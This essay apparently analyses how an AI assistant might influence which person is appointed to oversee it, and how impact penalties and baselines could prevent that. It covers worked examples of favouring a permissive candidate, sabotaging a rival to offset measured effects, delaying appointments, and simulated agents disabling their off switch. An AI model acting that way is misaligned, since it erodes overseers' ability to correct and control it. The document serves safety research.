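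Carey's broader concept of an impact incentive covers this case. An agent has an impact incentive on a variable if it tends to influence that variable, either as a means to more utility or as a side effect. In the 11-point variant, the path-specific assistant has an impact incentive on the roster but no instrumental control incentive. Anyone who reports that an assistant has "no incentive" over appointments should say which kind they mean.

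Watching the assistant would not reveal the difference, because an ordinary maximiser would also favour Ana's team here. The two would behave differently only if favouring her team had a present value between 7.5 and 10. The ordinary maximiser would then sacrifice present value to influence the appointment, while the path-specific assistant would help evenly.

### The mutual-information argument

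In the 11-point variant, the assistant understands the situation correctly. *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) describes a further problem that can arise when an agent has to learn how its world works. The paper criticises a recommender design from *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020). That recommender chooses posts by predicting what a user would click on if the posts had not changed the user's opinions, so it works like a path-specific objective.

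Armstrong and Gorman's example is a mobile game that chooses an opponent for each new player. A player who loses to someone with an expensive weapon may conclude that the weapon decided the match and buy it. To remove the game's incentive to exploit this, the designers make the game predict purchases as if the match had not changed the player's ranking of the weapons.

First suppose that the opponent carries either a cheap longsword or a flashy, expensive sword that is no better. The player learns that swords are useful in both cases, and only the player's ranking differs. With the ranking held fixed, the game predicts that the player will buy the longsword whichever sword the opponent carries, so the game gains nothing by giving the opponent the flashy one.

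Now replace the flashy sword with an expensive mace. A player who loses to a mace ranks maces more highly and also starts to learn how to use one. The game never meets a player who has learned about maces but still ranks the two weapons equally, yet this is the case that it has to predict. Two explanations fit its data:

- If purchases depend on the ranking, holding the ranking fixed leads the game to predict a longsword sale, and the method works.
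- If purchases depend on what the player has learned, the game predicts a mace sale and keeps matching new players against maces.

The ranking and the knowledge have mutual information, meaning that each provides information about the other. An agent can therefore use the unprotected variable as a stand-in for the protected one.

Project results could stand in for the roster in the same way. Suppose the team that got the most help in the company's past always supplied the next head. Later value was 20 when that team's manager was permissive and 10 when the manager was cautious. The assistant must now favour either Ana's team or Ben's. Each choice is worth 8 points of present value, and the designers fix Ana's chance of becoming head at 0.50 when computing the score.

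| What the assistant has learned | Score for favouring Ana's team | Score for favouring Ben's team |
|---|---|---|
| Later value depends on who is head | 23 | 23 |
| Later value depends on whose team had the best results | 28 | 18 |

Both lessons fit the company's past perfectly. If the assistant learns the second, it behaves as if it wanted Ana to get the post, which brings back the 10-point gap the designers meant to remove. A poor forecast of the roster would not bring the gap back, because the same forecast applies to every action. This error is in the assistant's model of what good project results lead to, and those results depend on its actions.

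More data would help, but Armstrong and Gorman warn that the informative cases may be unusual. An artist might buy the mace for its looks, ignoring the weapons' power, and the game might then base its treatment of every player on that artist's behaviour. Similarly, a company might have only one past case in which the most-helped team did not supply the head, perhaps because its manager resigned during a scandal. What the assistant learned from that year might apply poorly to an ordinary year under Ben.

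Armstrong and Gorman suggest avoiding the problem by using a random future event that the agent's decisions don't affect, as Armstrong's original indifference method does. However, the appointment of an overseer is not such an event.

A co-author of the criticised paper replied that an agent can still influence a variable even without a control incentive. The researchers had already renamed the concept to "instrumental control incentive" to distinguish it from control as a side effect. Armstrong answered that the danger was greater than that, because with mutual information an agent can learn to act as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable.

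Another commenter defended the method with an example in which it works. A recommender shows up to five links in turn, and the user leaves the first time a link doesn't appeal. A user clicks each cat link with probability 0.5. They click the first panda link with probability 0.4, but anyone who clicks it becomes interested in pandas and clicks all the rest. Cats get 0.97 clicks on average and pandas get 2, so an ordinary recommender shows pandas. If the change of interest is left out of the score, pandas get only 0.66, and the recommender shows cats. But this works because users are initially less likely to click a panda link than a cat link. If the initial probability for pandas were 0.6, they would get 1.38 even without the change of interest, and the recommender would show them, just as the assistant favours Ana's team when it is worth 11.

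The same commenter suggested holding the player's knowledge fixed in the score as well as the ranking. Designers could go on to hold other variables fixed, but each one would make the agent worse at its job, and eventually they might as well choose opponents at random. If the company held project results fixed, the assistant would have no reason to favour Ana's team, but it would also have no reason to help any team.

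### How a roster differs from a person's preferences

Farquhar and colleagues list several practical obstacles to their method, and two of them are smaller when the delicate state is a roster of overseers. The first is that designers must be able to observe the delicate state at least partly. An organisation knows who holds each post and when that changed, whereas a recommender's designers have to infer people's beliefs and tastes from evidence such as clicks. The second is that designers must decide which variables to include in the causal graph. "Head of oversight" is easier to define as a variable than "taste in news", and written rules describe at least part of how one holder of the post replaces another.

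Small influences are harder to see in the choice of an overseer than in users' tastes, because a post can have only one holder. A slight shift in tastes may show up in the averages of a recommender with thousands of users. If the assistant raises Ana's chance of getting the post from 0.50 to 0.55, the company sees only whether she got it.

Replacing an overseer also changes whose judgement counts. If an assistant talks Ben out of his caution, he is still in the post and may notice what happened, object or change his mind again. If Ana gets the post instead, nobody has manipulated Ben and his opinions about the assistant haven't changed, but they no longer limit what it does. Ana, who benefited from the assistant's influence, must now decide whether that influence was acceptable.

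### A committee that changes its decision though nobody changes their mind

Suppose a five-member safety committee votes 3 to 2 to stop all long-running agents at six in the evening. One of the three who voted for the rule then leaves and is replaced by an engineer who has always thought it too strict. She has an excellent record, which the assistant contributed to. The committee now votes 3 to 2 to drop the rule, although no past or present member has changed their mind.

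A path-specific objective that protected each person's preferences would not prevent this. It would cut every path from the assistant's actions to what those people believe, but leave the path through records and membership to the vote. If later value is 20 without the rule and 10 with it, the assistant can gain nothing by persuading a member but 10 points by getting one replaced. Protecting only preferences could therefore push an assistant towards influencing appointments, because it removes the reward for persuasion.

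The designers could also treat the committee's membership, powers and voting rules as delicate. Or they could protect the committee's final decision, which would cover all of these at once. But the assistant would then get no credit for honest advice that improved a decision, so it would have little reason to give any.

The committee's stability depends partly on its margin. Changing the decision would require replacing three members with opponents if the vote were 5 to 0, but only one if the margin were a single vote.

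Voting can also magnify a small influence on appointments. Suppose all five seats fall vacant over several years, and each new member is equally likely to support or oppose the rule. The chance that a majority opposes it is 0.50. If the assistant's ordinary work raises the chance of an opponent in each seat to 0.55, independently of the others, the chance of an opposing majority rises to 0.59. At 0.60 for each seat, it is 0.68. The chance of an opposing majority rises by nearly twice as much as the chance of an opponent in any one seat, so auditing each seat separately would underestimate the effect.

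### Which principal the agent should serve

Potham and Harms want an AI system's overriding aim to be to empower its principals. Harms writes that empowerment looks like a natural opposite of manipulation, but that it is unclear whom the system should empower when some of the possible principals would exist only as a result of its actions. He has proposed a formal measure to deal with this problem, but he calls that part half-baked. The roster may therefore still need separate protection, even if a person who fully controls the system has little to fear from it.

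The assistant could help Ana get the post and then empower her, or it could let Ben win and empower him. Either would satisfy an instruction to empower the principal. The instruction might even give the assistant a reason to favour Ana. If the assistant measured empowerment by how much it enabled its principal to do, it would probably score higher under the head who gave it more work, so it would have the same reason to influence the appointment as it had under the original objective.

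Empowering the current head would protect the succession only if that head chooses the next one. If the board chooses, the assistant would also have to protect the board's choice, and then the choice made by whoever selects the board's members. The company would have to decide how far up this chain the assistant's duty extends.

It is also unclear whether a group can be a principal. In *AI Corrigibility Debate Max Harms vs Jeremy Gillen*, Harms describes the principal as the human, or group of humans, who is supposed to be in charge. Elsewhere he lists as an open question whether a team can really fill this role. For the safety committee, the answer affects what counts as a change of principal. Replacing one of the five members changes the principal if the principal is those five people, but not if it is the committee as an institution.

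A group also needs a rule for combining its members' instructions. If the assistant obeyed whichever member wrote to it last, one person could overrule the other four. A majority rule avoids this, but when the vote is 3 to 2, the assistant's instructions depend on who holds a single seat.

Harms also asks why a principal's present instructions should outrank past ones. When the principal is one person, a natural answer seems to be that the person has learned something or had second thoughts. But Ana's instructions outrank her predecessor's because the company has given her the post, even if he knows more than she does and hasn't changed his mind. If the assistant's work decided who got the post, it also decided whose instructions take priority.

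The outgoing head could order the assistant to stay out of the contest. This would protect the appointment if the assistant obeyed until the new head took over, and Ana could cancel the order afterwards without undoing that protection. But the outgoing head should not be able to order the assistant to ignore the next head altogether, because the company could then no longer correct the assistant by appointing someone new.

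Future instructions raise a similar problem. Harms asks whether an agent should give any weight to a command that it strongly expects. Suppose the assistant thinks Ana will probably win and starts working as she would want before the committee has met. It might set up the wider range of tasks that she plans to allow, beginning with her own team, where people already want them. Her results would improve just as the committee was comparing the candidates, so by acting on its prediction the assistant would make her more likely to win.

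## Penalising the effects that remain

When favouring Ana's team is worth 11 points of present value, the path-specific assistant favours her team by a score of 26 to 25. The company could discourage this by subtracting a penalty from the assistant's score when its choice changes Ana's chance of getting the post. Researchers developed such penalties for agents that might break a vase on the way to a goal, and most of the experiments use small simulated worlds. Using them for appointments goes beyond that work, and some design choices that suit vases work badly when the penalty concerns people.

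### A baseline, a measure and a weight

Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, describes a side effect as a disruption that is unnecessary for achieving the agent's objective. If a robot carrying boxes breaks a vase it could have gone round, that is a side effect. Breaking eggs to make an omelette is not, because the robot has to break them. In Ana and Ben's company, the 0.05 shift from helping evenly is like the broken eggs, because the assistant can't help evenly without causing it. The further 0.25 from favouring Ana's team is like the broken vase, because the assistant could avoid it by giving up one point.

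Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent this score:

task reward − weight × deviation from the baseline

The baseline is the state with which the designers compare the agent's results. The deviation measures how far the results differ from it, and the weight sets how much task reward a given deviation cancels out. A suitable weight makes the penalty larger than the small gain from walking through the vase but smaller than the reward for the omelette.

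Suppose the baseline is Ana's chance of being appointed if the assistant does nothing, which is 0.50, and the deviation is the absolute change from that baseline. If the deviation is given a weight of w, doing nothing scores 15, helping evenly scores 25 − 0.05w, and favouring Ana's team scores 26 − 0.30w. Favouring her team therefore scores highest when w is below 4, helping evenly when w is between 4 and 200, and doing nothing when w is above 200.

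The path-specific objective removed every path from the assistant's decision through the roster to its score. The penalty adds one back, because the score now depends on Ana's actual chance. The assistant therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the roster again. It gains by keeping her chance near the baseline instead of raising it, so the choice of baseline determines what it will try to do.

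### Three baselines and how each fails

A **starting-state baseline** compares the world with how it was when the agent began, so it penalises change whoever causes it. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. The agent earns its reward by reaching a goal square and can get there just as fast without touching the dish. With this baseline and either of the two more sensitive deviation measures they tested, the agent took the dish off the belt, which they call interference, because it would have been penalised for the irreversible change when the customer ate the dish.

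For an appointment, the starting state is the present roster. Suppose the penalty is w times the chance that someone other than the present head holds the post. If the committee makes an appointment, that chance is 1, and favouring Ana's team scores 26 − w. Suppose also that the assistant can delay the appointment, perhaps by finding more files for the committee to review, that delaying loses 1 point, and that later value is 15 if the present head stays. Favouring Ana's team and delaying then scores 25 and incurs no penalty, so a penalty with w above 1 makes the assistant delay when it otherwise would not.

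An **inaction baseline** compares the world with how it would be if the agent had never acted. It is meant to exclude outcomes that the agent did not cause from the penalty. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) explains that this baseline represents what happens by default, which need not be good or safe.

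The known failure of this approach is offsetting. In another test from 2018, a vase on a conveyor belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. With an inaction baseline, most versions of the penalty led the agent to take the vase off, collect the reward and put it back to break. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the agent kept being penalised while the vase was intact.

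Ana's 0.50 is an inaction baseline. Suppose that, after helping evenly, the assistant can spend 1 point to push her chance back down to 0.50, for example by raising doubts with the committee about her team's results.

| Assistant's action | w = 0 | w = 10 | w = 30 | w = 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Help all teams evenly | 25 | 24.5 | 23.5 | 12.5 |
| Favour Ana's team | 26 | 23 | 17 | −49 |
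| Help evenly, then undermine Ana | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |

The assistant undermines her once the weight w exceeds 20. A weight above 200 no longer makes it stop work, because helping and then undermining her always scores 24. The company would want a weight between 4 and 20, but in other cases there may be no suitable weight. If favouring Ana's team were worth 16 points instead of 11, helping evenly would beat favouring her team only above a weight of 24, where undermining her would score higher than both, so no weight would make the assistant help evenly without undermining her.

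Some offsetting is desirable. In an example from the 2020 paper, an agent opens a door to go to the shops, and the wind will knock over a vase indoors unless the agent closes the door. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that an agent should undo an effect only if the effect is not part of its task. Under this rule, the assistant should undo its effect on the appointment. But it could do that by sharing Ana's tools with Ben's team or by damaging Ana's reputation, and the rule does not distinguish between the two. Krakovna and colleagues also suggest rewarding the agent in every state where its task remains complete. This would stop the assistant from reversing its work for Ana's team, but not from criticising Ana to the committee.

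A **stepwise-inaction baseline** is what would happen if the agent did nothing at the current step, given everything it has already done. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced it to prevent offsetting. Once the agent has rescued the vase, an intact vase is the default, so the agent receives no further penalty for it. Similarly, Ana's default chance is 0.55 once the assistant has helped evenly, so pushing it back to 0.50 would bring a second penalty.

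However, a simple stepwise comparison misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact at the next step, and by the time it hits the ground, it would break even if the agent did nothing further. Effects on appointments are often delayed too. An assistant's work may affect a decision about who heads oversight six months later, but on almost any working day the same person holds the post whether or not the assistant works that day.

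The usual remedy is to simulate the future twice at each step, once after the action and once after doing nothing, with the agent inactive from then on in both. This penalises the breakage from the falling vase, but it doesn't solve the door problem. The agent is penalised for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door later. Once it is outside, the simulation of doing nothing already includes the broken vase, so the agent has no reason to go back and close the door.

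An appointment could produce the same problem. Suppose the assistant has to give a new tool to Ana's team first, which raises her chance of appointment from 0.50 to 0.60. Giving it to Ben's team as well would lose the assistant 0.1 points and bring her chance back to 0.50. With the inaction baseline, sharing the tool reduces the penalty by 0.10w, so the assistant shares it once w exceeds 1. With the stepwise baseline, it has already incurred the penalty for the first change, and sharing would add a penalty for another change of 0.10, so it doesn't share the tool at any value of w.

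Stopping work can also be harmful. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment means a crash. Because the agent's actions are compared with a crash, it gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Suppose the assistant is halfway through a launch for Ben's team, and stopping now would raise Ana's chance to 0.90, while finishing would leave it at 0.50. The stepwise penalty for finishing is then 0.40w. A baseline that includes some useful work would avoid this, but the designers would have to decide which work to include.

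Even with a good baseline, a penalty that compares only averages can miss an effect. Krakovna and colleagues describe a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should not interfere in those cases, and should not break the vase in the others, so the penalty should compare each outcome with what would have happened in that particular case. An assistant that reversed the committee's selection criteria, as in the earlier example of a growing or shrinking market, could leave Ana's chance at 0.50 and incur no penalty. A case-by-case penalty would detect this change, but Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to calculate one outside a simulation.

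### Measuring the agent's own options

The simplest deviation measure is whether the agent can still return to the baseline. In one of the 2018 tests, a box blocks the way to a goal. The agent can take a short route that pushes the box permanently into a corner, or a slightly longer one that leaves the box where the agent can move it again. Neither route lets the agent and the box both return to their starting positions, so this measure gave the two routes the same maximum penalty. The agent took the short route with all three baselines.

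A yes-or-no measure of influence would fail in the same way for Ana and Ben. If any change in Ana's chance carries a penalty of w, favouring her team scores 26 − w and helping evenly scores 25 − w. The assistant would favour her team for every w up to 11 and do nothing above that.

Relative reachability is more sensitive. It measures how much harder each possible state of the world is for the agent to reach from the present state than from the baseline, and averages these reductions in reachability. Pushing the box into the corner rules out more states than pushing it aside, so the agent took the longer route. When Krakovna and colleagues combined this measure with the stepwise baseline, the agent behaved well in all three worlds (the sushi, the vase and the box).

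Attainable utility preservation replaces states with goals. Turner and colleagues give the agent a set of extra goals, which can be random. For each goal i, they calculate the best score that the agent could achieve if it took action a first, Q_i(a), and if it did nothing first, Q_i(∅). The penalty is

Σ |Q_i(a) − Q_i(∅)|

divided by a scaling term, usually the sum of the Q_i(∅). Turner and colleagues reason that an action with little effect on many unrelated goals probably also has little effect on whatever goal the designers should have specified. They used 30 random goals by default, and found that five were enough.

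With the stepwise baseline and simulated futures, this agent achieved the best outcome in all five of Turner and colleagues' test worlds. Changing one design choice at a time brought back specific faults. With a starting-state baseline, the agent blocked a moving pallet that it should have left alone. With an inaction baseline, it put a rescued vase back on the belt. When they penalised only decreases in attainable utility, the agent disabled its off switch, because avoiding shutdown let it achieve more than it could by default. Krakovna and colleagues found the same difference between penalising all changes and penalising only decreases in their off-switch test with the inaction baseline, but warned that penalising increases can also prevent improvements that people want.

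The 2020 paper derives a similar measure from the idea that people may want the agent to do something else in the same environment afterwards. The agent earns extra reward for remaining able to complete a randomly chosen future task. On its own, this reward makes the agent take the sushi, because some future tasks might need it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add an imaginary second agent that has done nothing so far, and reward the first agent for a future task only once both have completed it. They prove that this removes the incentive to interfere if the environment contains no chance events.

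In the tests, the exact version of this method caused no side effects or interference in the worlds where it could run. It ran out of memory in the hardest world, where the agent had to collect three coins without pushing boxes into bad positions. A neural-network approximation caused about one side effect per episode there, compared with three for an agent rewarded only for reversibility, so the method was only partly reliable even in a small puzzle.

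*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that the future-task method and attainable utility preservation protect the agent's own options. These can be the wrong thing to protect when the agent can influence who oversees it. Suppose the assistant can do 20 kinds of task if Ana is head and 10 if Ben is, and favouring Ana's team raises the expected number from 15 to 18. A measure that counts only decreases would not penalise this, but it would penalise the assistant for helping Ben enough to lower Ana's chance. The designers would have built in a preference for permissive overseers, by the same mechanism that led the agent to disable its off switch. Penalising increases as well would correct this, but only because Ana happens to give the assistant more options. If both candidates gave it the same number of options, neither version would penalise it for influencing the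 appointment.

### What to measure for a roster

A roster measure should instead concern the overseers. It could track who is likely to hold each post, what the overseers would decide, or what their posts allow them to do. The next table compares these with the assistant's own options. It assumes a 0.90 probability that Ana would approve a request to run agents overnight, and a 0.20 probability that Ben would.

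| What the designers measure | Change if the assistant helps evenly | Change if it favours Ana's team |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's chance of getting the post | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Chance that the new head approves overnight work | 0.035 | 0.21 |
| Powers of the post | 0 | 0 |
| Kinds of task open to the assistant | 0.5 | 3 |

Appointment probabilities are the most direct measure, and they don't require anyone to predict how a candidate would behave. For several candidates, the designers could add up the absolute changes in their probabilities and halve the total, so that moving the post for certain from one person to another counts as 1. But replacing Ben with someone who would make nearly identical decisions would then incur the same penalty as replacing him with someone who would abolish every limit on the assistant.

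Measuring judgement avoids this by comparing the overseers' likely decisions on a set of test questions. It also works for committees, and it would detect persuasion as well as appointments, since either could change the decisions. But it would discourage honest advice, as protecting a committee's final decision would. Someone also has to predict how people would vote on questions they have not yet faced.

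*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) offers a way to build such a measure. Carroll and colleagues first train a model on past interactions to predict how a new recommender would change users' preferences. They then define "safe shifts", which are changes they trust not to be particularly harmful, and penalise departures from them. The safe shifts they use are no change at all and the change that would occur if the user saw random items. They measure a departure by estimating how much the user, with the safe preferences, would have valued the items chosen under the new recommender.

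Carroll and colleagues tested the penalty in a simulation where they knew exactly how users' preferences changed. A recommender trained for long-term engagement scored 7.49 on engagement, but −0.08 when they valued its items by users' initial preferences and −1.09 by the random-item preferences. Adding the penalty lowered engagement to 5.28 and raised the other two scores to 6.21 and 4.57. Some improvement is to be expected, because the penalised recommender was trained on those same measures. The more useful finding is that training with a model of preference change learned from past data worked almost as well, giving 5.48, 5.61 and 4.43. The learned model estimated the unpenalised recommender's total score at 7.17 when it was actually 3.36, but it still ranked the two recommenders correctly. Carroll and colleagues do not claim that these results from simulated users would hold for real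 people.

A company could adapt this by asking how the person who would otherwise have become head would judge the assistant's work under the actual head. If Ben would approve of nearly everything the assistant did under Ana, her appointment made little difference to oversight. The designers should calculate this penalty before the appointment and stop applying it afterwards. Otherwise, the assistant would have a reason to disobey Ana whenever Ben would have disagreed with her.

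Measuring the overseer's powers is the closest equivalent of reachability and attainable utility. The designers could list what an overseer may need to do, such as stopping the agents, revoking a permission or ordering retraining, and measure how well the holder of the post could do each. This would detect a transfer of the off switch to another department, which a measure of Ana's chance of appointment would miss. But Ana's appointment leaves the powers of the post unchanged, so the measured effect is zero. A company that wants to protect both the post's powers and the choice of who fills it would need to combine this measure with one of the others.

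### The cost of choosing the wrong weight

Too large a penalty weight makes an agent useless, and the threshold depends on details of the measure. In Turner and colleagues' tests, reaching the goal earns 1 point and ends the episode. Because the agent can't pursue any of its extra goals after that, the scaled penalty for finishing equals the weight. With a weight above 1, finishing scores less than zero, so the agent never finishes.

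In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) object that attainable utility preservation offers no principled way to choose the penalty's weight. They propose raising the weight after bad outcomes and lowering it after good ones. That would be difficult for appointments, because a company may choose a head of oversight only once every few years and usually cannot tell whether the assistant's work decided the result.

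*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) gives some idea of how much a penalty reduces usefulness. It studies language-model agents that grant favours to one team, which can harm another team that is absent. Penalising harmful favours reduced the rate of harm among favours designed as traps from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also reduced the share of favours that the agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the requesters' success fell by the same amount. Ben's team is in a similar position when Ana asks for help, because the assistant's work for her can harm his prospects without involving him. The same experiments suggest that feedback on the downstream effects of earlier favours can help agents keep granting favours in safer ways.

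### Harms's measure and the debate about it

In his formal measure of corrigibility, Harms tried to avoid setting a weight. An agent that aimed only to empower its principal might rewrite the principal's values if this made the principal more powerful. He therefore multiplied two terms:

empowerment × similarity

Empowerment is the increase in the principal's expected power compared with the null policy, under which the AI takes no action. Similarity is how closely the principal's probable values under the AI's policy match those under the null policy, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). Harms multiplied the two because he did not know how many units of empowerment a given change in values should be worth.

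Multiplying still implies a rate of exchange. Suppose we apply the formula to the appointment, replacing empowerment with the gain in path-specific score over doing nothing, and the principal's values with the candidates' chances. Harms suggests e^(−D) as a possible similarity function, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Helping evenly gains 10 points with a similarity of 0.995, for a score of 9.95. Favouring Ana's team gains 11 with a similarity of 0.825, for a score of about 9.07. The assistant therefore helps evenly, but it would favour her team again if that gained 13 points.

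Harms himself thought the similarity term was too restrictive. It discourages an AI from helping people revise their values in ways they would endorse, even by talking to them about the history of philosophy. As in the vase example, it could also lead the AI to offset its own effects, in this case by brainwashing the principal into unlearning whatever they had learned through the AI.

A commenter raised the further problem that if the AI has to keep the principal's values close to what they would have been without it, it can't defend the principal against manipulation by others, perhaps not even on request. Harms agreed and thought the problem was worse, because the AI also could not let the principal use a general tool it had provided, such as a fortress, to keep manipulators out. In the extreme, the AI might itself manipulate the principal to reproduce the influence others would have had.

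An inaction baseline has the same effect when applied to an appointment. Suppose outsiders forge references that would raise Ana's chance of being appointed from 0.50 to 0.70 if the assistant did nothing. If the assistant reports the forgery, her chance returns to 0.50, a change of 0.20 from the baseline. With a penalty weight of 10, the assistant loses 2 points for its honest report.

Harms replied that the comparison should probably cover only one time step. He imagined an AI that has a tiny chance of freezing for one minute and otherwise acts normally. The comparison is then with what the principal would value if the AI froze for just that minute. The AI could build the fortress on request, because one idle minute would make almost no difference to the principal's values. He acknowledged that the principal's values could still end up far from what they would have been if the AI had never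 acted.

For appointments, those small differences can add up to a decisive one. If the designers compare who holds the post during a single day, the measure misses nearly all of the assistant's influence, because its work doesn't change who holds the post until the day of the appointment. If they compare forecasts of Ana's chance instead, gradual influence receives little penalty. Raising her chance from 0.50 to 0.80 in one step gives a similarity of 0.825. Doing it in 30 steps of 0.01 gives a similarity above 0.999 at every step, and the product of all 30 is still about 0.993. The divergence grows roughly with the square of a small shift, so splitting one large shift into many small ones reduces the total. A penalty proportional to the change avoids this weakness, provided the company can detect shifts as small as 0.01, because 30 of them receive the same total penalty as one shift of 0.30.

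Another commenter suggested giving each instruction an approved amount of influence, based on what is typical when the instruction is carried out in ordinary ways. An AI teaching philosophy could then change the principal's mind to an ordinary degree, without steering the principal or avoiding all influence. Harms found the idea promising but worried that the AI might use up its allowance on a trade, such as influencing the principal for a propagandist in return for resources. Similarly, an assistant with an allowance of 0.05 for each appointment could use all of it to favour the candidate who would permit the most work.

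Harms later withdrew the formalism because of a different fault, in its power term. That term is the difference between two averages. The first measures how good the outcome is, by a given set of values, when a person acts on those values. The second measures the same thing when the person acts on different values. To make the AI respond to people's actions instead of reading their minds, the formula pairs the action in the first average with unrelated underlying values, but in the second average the action and the underlying values match.

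An AI that could compare people's actions with their values would therefore score highly by obeying people when their actions and values differed and making the world terrible when they matched, because a bad outcome in the second average increases the difference. People's actions usually match their values, so the AI would usually make the world terrible. Harms considered several repairs, found problems with them, and recommended keeping the formula only as a cautionary tale. He still thinks corrigibility is a promising aim. Withdrawing the formula did not settle the objections to the similarity term, which would apply equally to a version with a sound measure of power.

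## Choosing a baseline when all help affects careers

The penalty on changes to Ana's chance used a baseline of 0.50, which is her chance if the assistant does nothing. We could state that figure because the example is invented. A company whose teams have worked with an assistant for two years can't look up its baseline, because every record the committee reads includes the assistant's work. The company would have to estimate how well each team would have done alone, which projects it would have attempted and whom it would have hired.

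Switching the assistant off wouldn't reveal the figure either, because teams plan around the help they expect. Suppose Ana's team has a launch next month that depends on the assistant, and Ben's team has nothing comparable. Ana's chance would be 0.50 if the assistant had never arrived, but might fall to 0.35 if it stopped work today. "No help" could mean either case. Equal help for both teams raises her chance by 0.05 from the 0.50 baseline, or by 0.20 from the 0.35 baseline.

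Civil servants face a similar difficulty before elections. The UK Government's *May 2026 Elections* (2026) is guidance for officials in the weeks before votes in Scotland, Wales and parts of England. It lets ministers postpone sensitive announcements, but they must weigh this against any implication that "deferral itself could influence the political outcome".

### Requirements for a baseline

The failures of earlier penalties suggest five requirements for a baseline that a company could use for appointments. These requirements extend the research on side effects, where they don't appear in this form.

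- The company can compute the baseline from what it knows or can reasonably estimate.
- The assistant can do useful work without losing so many points that it stops.
- The assistant gains nothing by sabotaging a candidate or delaying the appointment.
- The assistant can defend a lawful process, for example by reporting a forged reference.
- Favouritism shows up as a departure from the baseline.

The next table applies four possible baselines to the three original actions. The 0.52 figure is also invented and represents a company where human staff support the teams instead.

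| Baseline | Ana's chance in the baseline | Change if the assistant does nothing | Change if it helps evenly | Change if it favours Ana's team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company never deployed the assistant | 0.50 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Human staff support the teams | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| The assistant helps evenly | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.25 |
| The committee applies its rule to the actual records | Same as her actual chance | 0 | 0 | 0 |

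### A company that never deployed the assistant

Someone worried about slow drift would favour this baseline because it is fixed. If the assistant gives permissive managers a small advantage every year, this baseline counts all of those gains, including the earlier ones that a baseline reset each January would leave out. Ben might favour it too, if he thinks he would have won before the assistant came.

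This baseline is hard to compute. The policy baseline that Farquhar and colleagues prefer needs a good simulation of the whole system, which may be feasible for one quarter in one department. A simulation that starts several years back would have to predict who joined the company, who left and what it tried to build. The baseline also has a logical gap in Ana and Ben's case, because they are competing to oversee the company's AI assistant, and a company that had never deployed one would have no such post to fill.

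Even if someone could supply the 0.50, this baseline would have the same faults as other inaction baselines. These include giving the system a motive to undermine Ana after it has helped everyone, and penalising it for exposing a forgery that favoured her.

### An ordinary substitute

A manager who sees the assistant as another tool might compare it with whatever it replaced. The same comparison could come up in court disputes about automated medicine. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) imagine a patient who dies because an automated system missed an operable tumour. The family and the hospital agree that the patient would probably have lived with a human diagnosis. But the hospital argues that using the system is the best policy overall, so the only fair comparison is with outcomes that were possible under that policy.

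For appointments, "human staff instead" has two meanings. One is that human staff would have done exactly the same work for the same teams, so the committee would have seen the same results. Ana's baseline chance would then rise to 0.80 whenever the assistant favoured her team, and the favouritism would not show up in the measurement.

One possible baseline is what the company's staff would have done without the assistant, which is probably much less work, divided according to their managers' priorities. The 0.52 in the table is a baseline of this kind. The company could estimate it from records of how it assigned support staff before it had the assistant, but those records go out of date and may reflect old favouritism. If a director used to lend the best engineers to friends, an assistant that treated everyone fairly would lose points for departing from that habit.

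A human substitute makes a better baseline than a spreadsheet when something goes wrong with the appointment. A conscientious colleague who found a forged reference would report it, so the baseline would already include a report, and the assistant's own report would not count as influence. If the substitute were a spreadsheet, the forgery would succeed in the baseline, so reporting it would count as influence.

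### Even-handed help

Most people who accept that AI assistance is now a normal part of work would probably favour comparing the assistant's conduct with even help for everyone eligible. We can turn this comparison into a penalty, using the variant in which favouring Ana's team is worth 11 points of present value. We start from the path-specific scores and subtract a weight, w, times the distance between Ana's chance and 0.55. In the last action, the assistant helps evenly and then gives up a point to lower her chance back to 0.50.

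| Assistant's action | w = 0 | w = 10 | w = 30 | w = 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 15 | 14.5 | 13.5 | 2.5 |
| Help all teams evenly | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Favour Ana's team | 26 | 23.5 | 18.5 | −36.5 |
| Help evenly, then undermine Ana | 24 | 23.5 | 22.5 | 11.5 |

Favouring Ana's team scores 26 − 0.25w, which is less than the score for helping the teams evenly once w exceeds 4. Refusing to help is now penalised too. The system no longer has a motive to offset its help, because helping evenly leaves Ana's chance at the baseline, and moving it away from there lowers the score.

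With "do nothing" as the baseline, only weights between 4 and 20 led the assistant to help evenly and leave Ana alone. With the new baseline, any weight above 4 does. If favouring her team were worth 16 points, no weight would work with the old baseline, but any weight above 24 would work with the new one.

A very large weight can still cause harm when circumstances change. Suppose a serious fault appears in the software that Ana's team runs. Repairing it is worth 30 points and raises her chance by 0.15. With w = 250, the penalty for the repair is 37.5 points, so the assistant does not repair the fault. The designers could avoid this by including urgent repairs in the baseline, whichever team needs them.

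The baseline should include reporting irregularities too, or the assistant would again lose points for an honest report. Suppose forged references would raise Ana's chance to 0.75. If the baseline is "help evenly and report any forgery you find", her baseline chance stays at 0.55, and the assistant is penalized 0.20w for keeping quiet. The baseline should also keep the appointment on its normal date, and the penalty should depend on who holds the post on that date, so that a delay counts as a departure.

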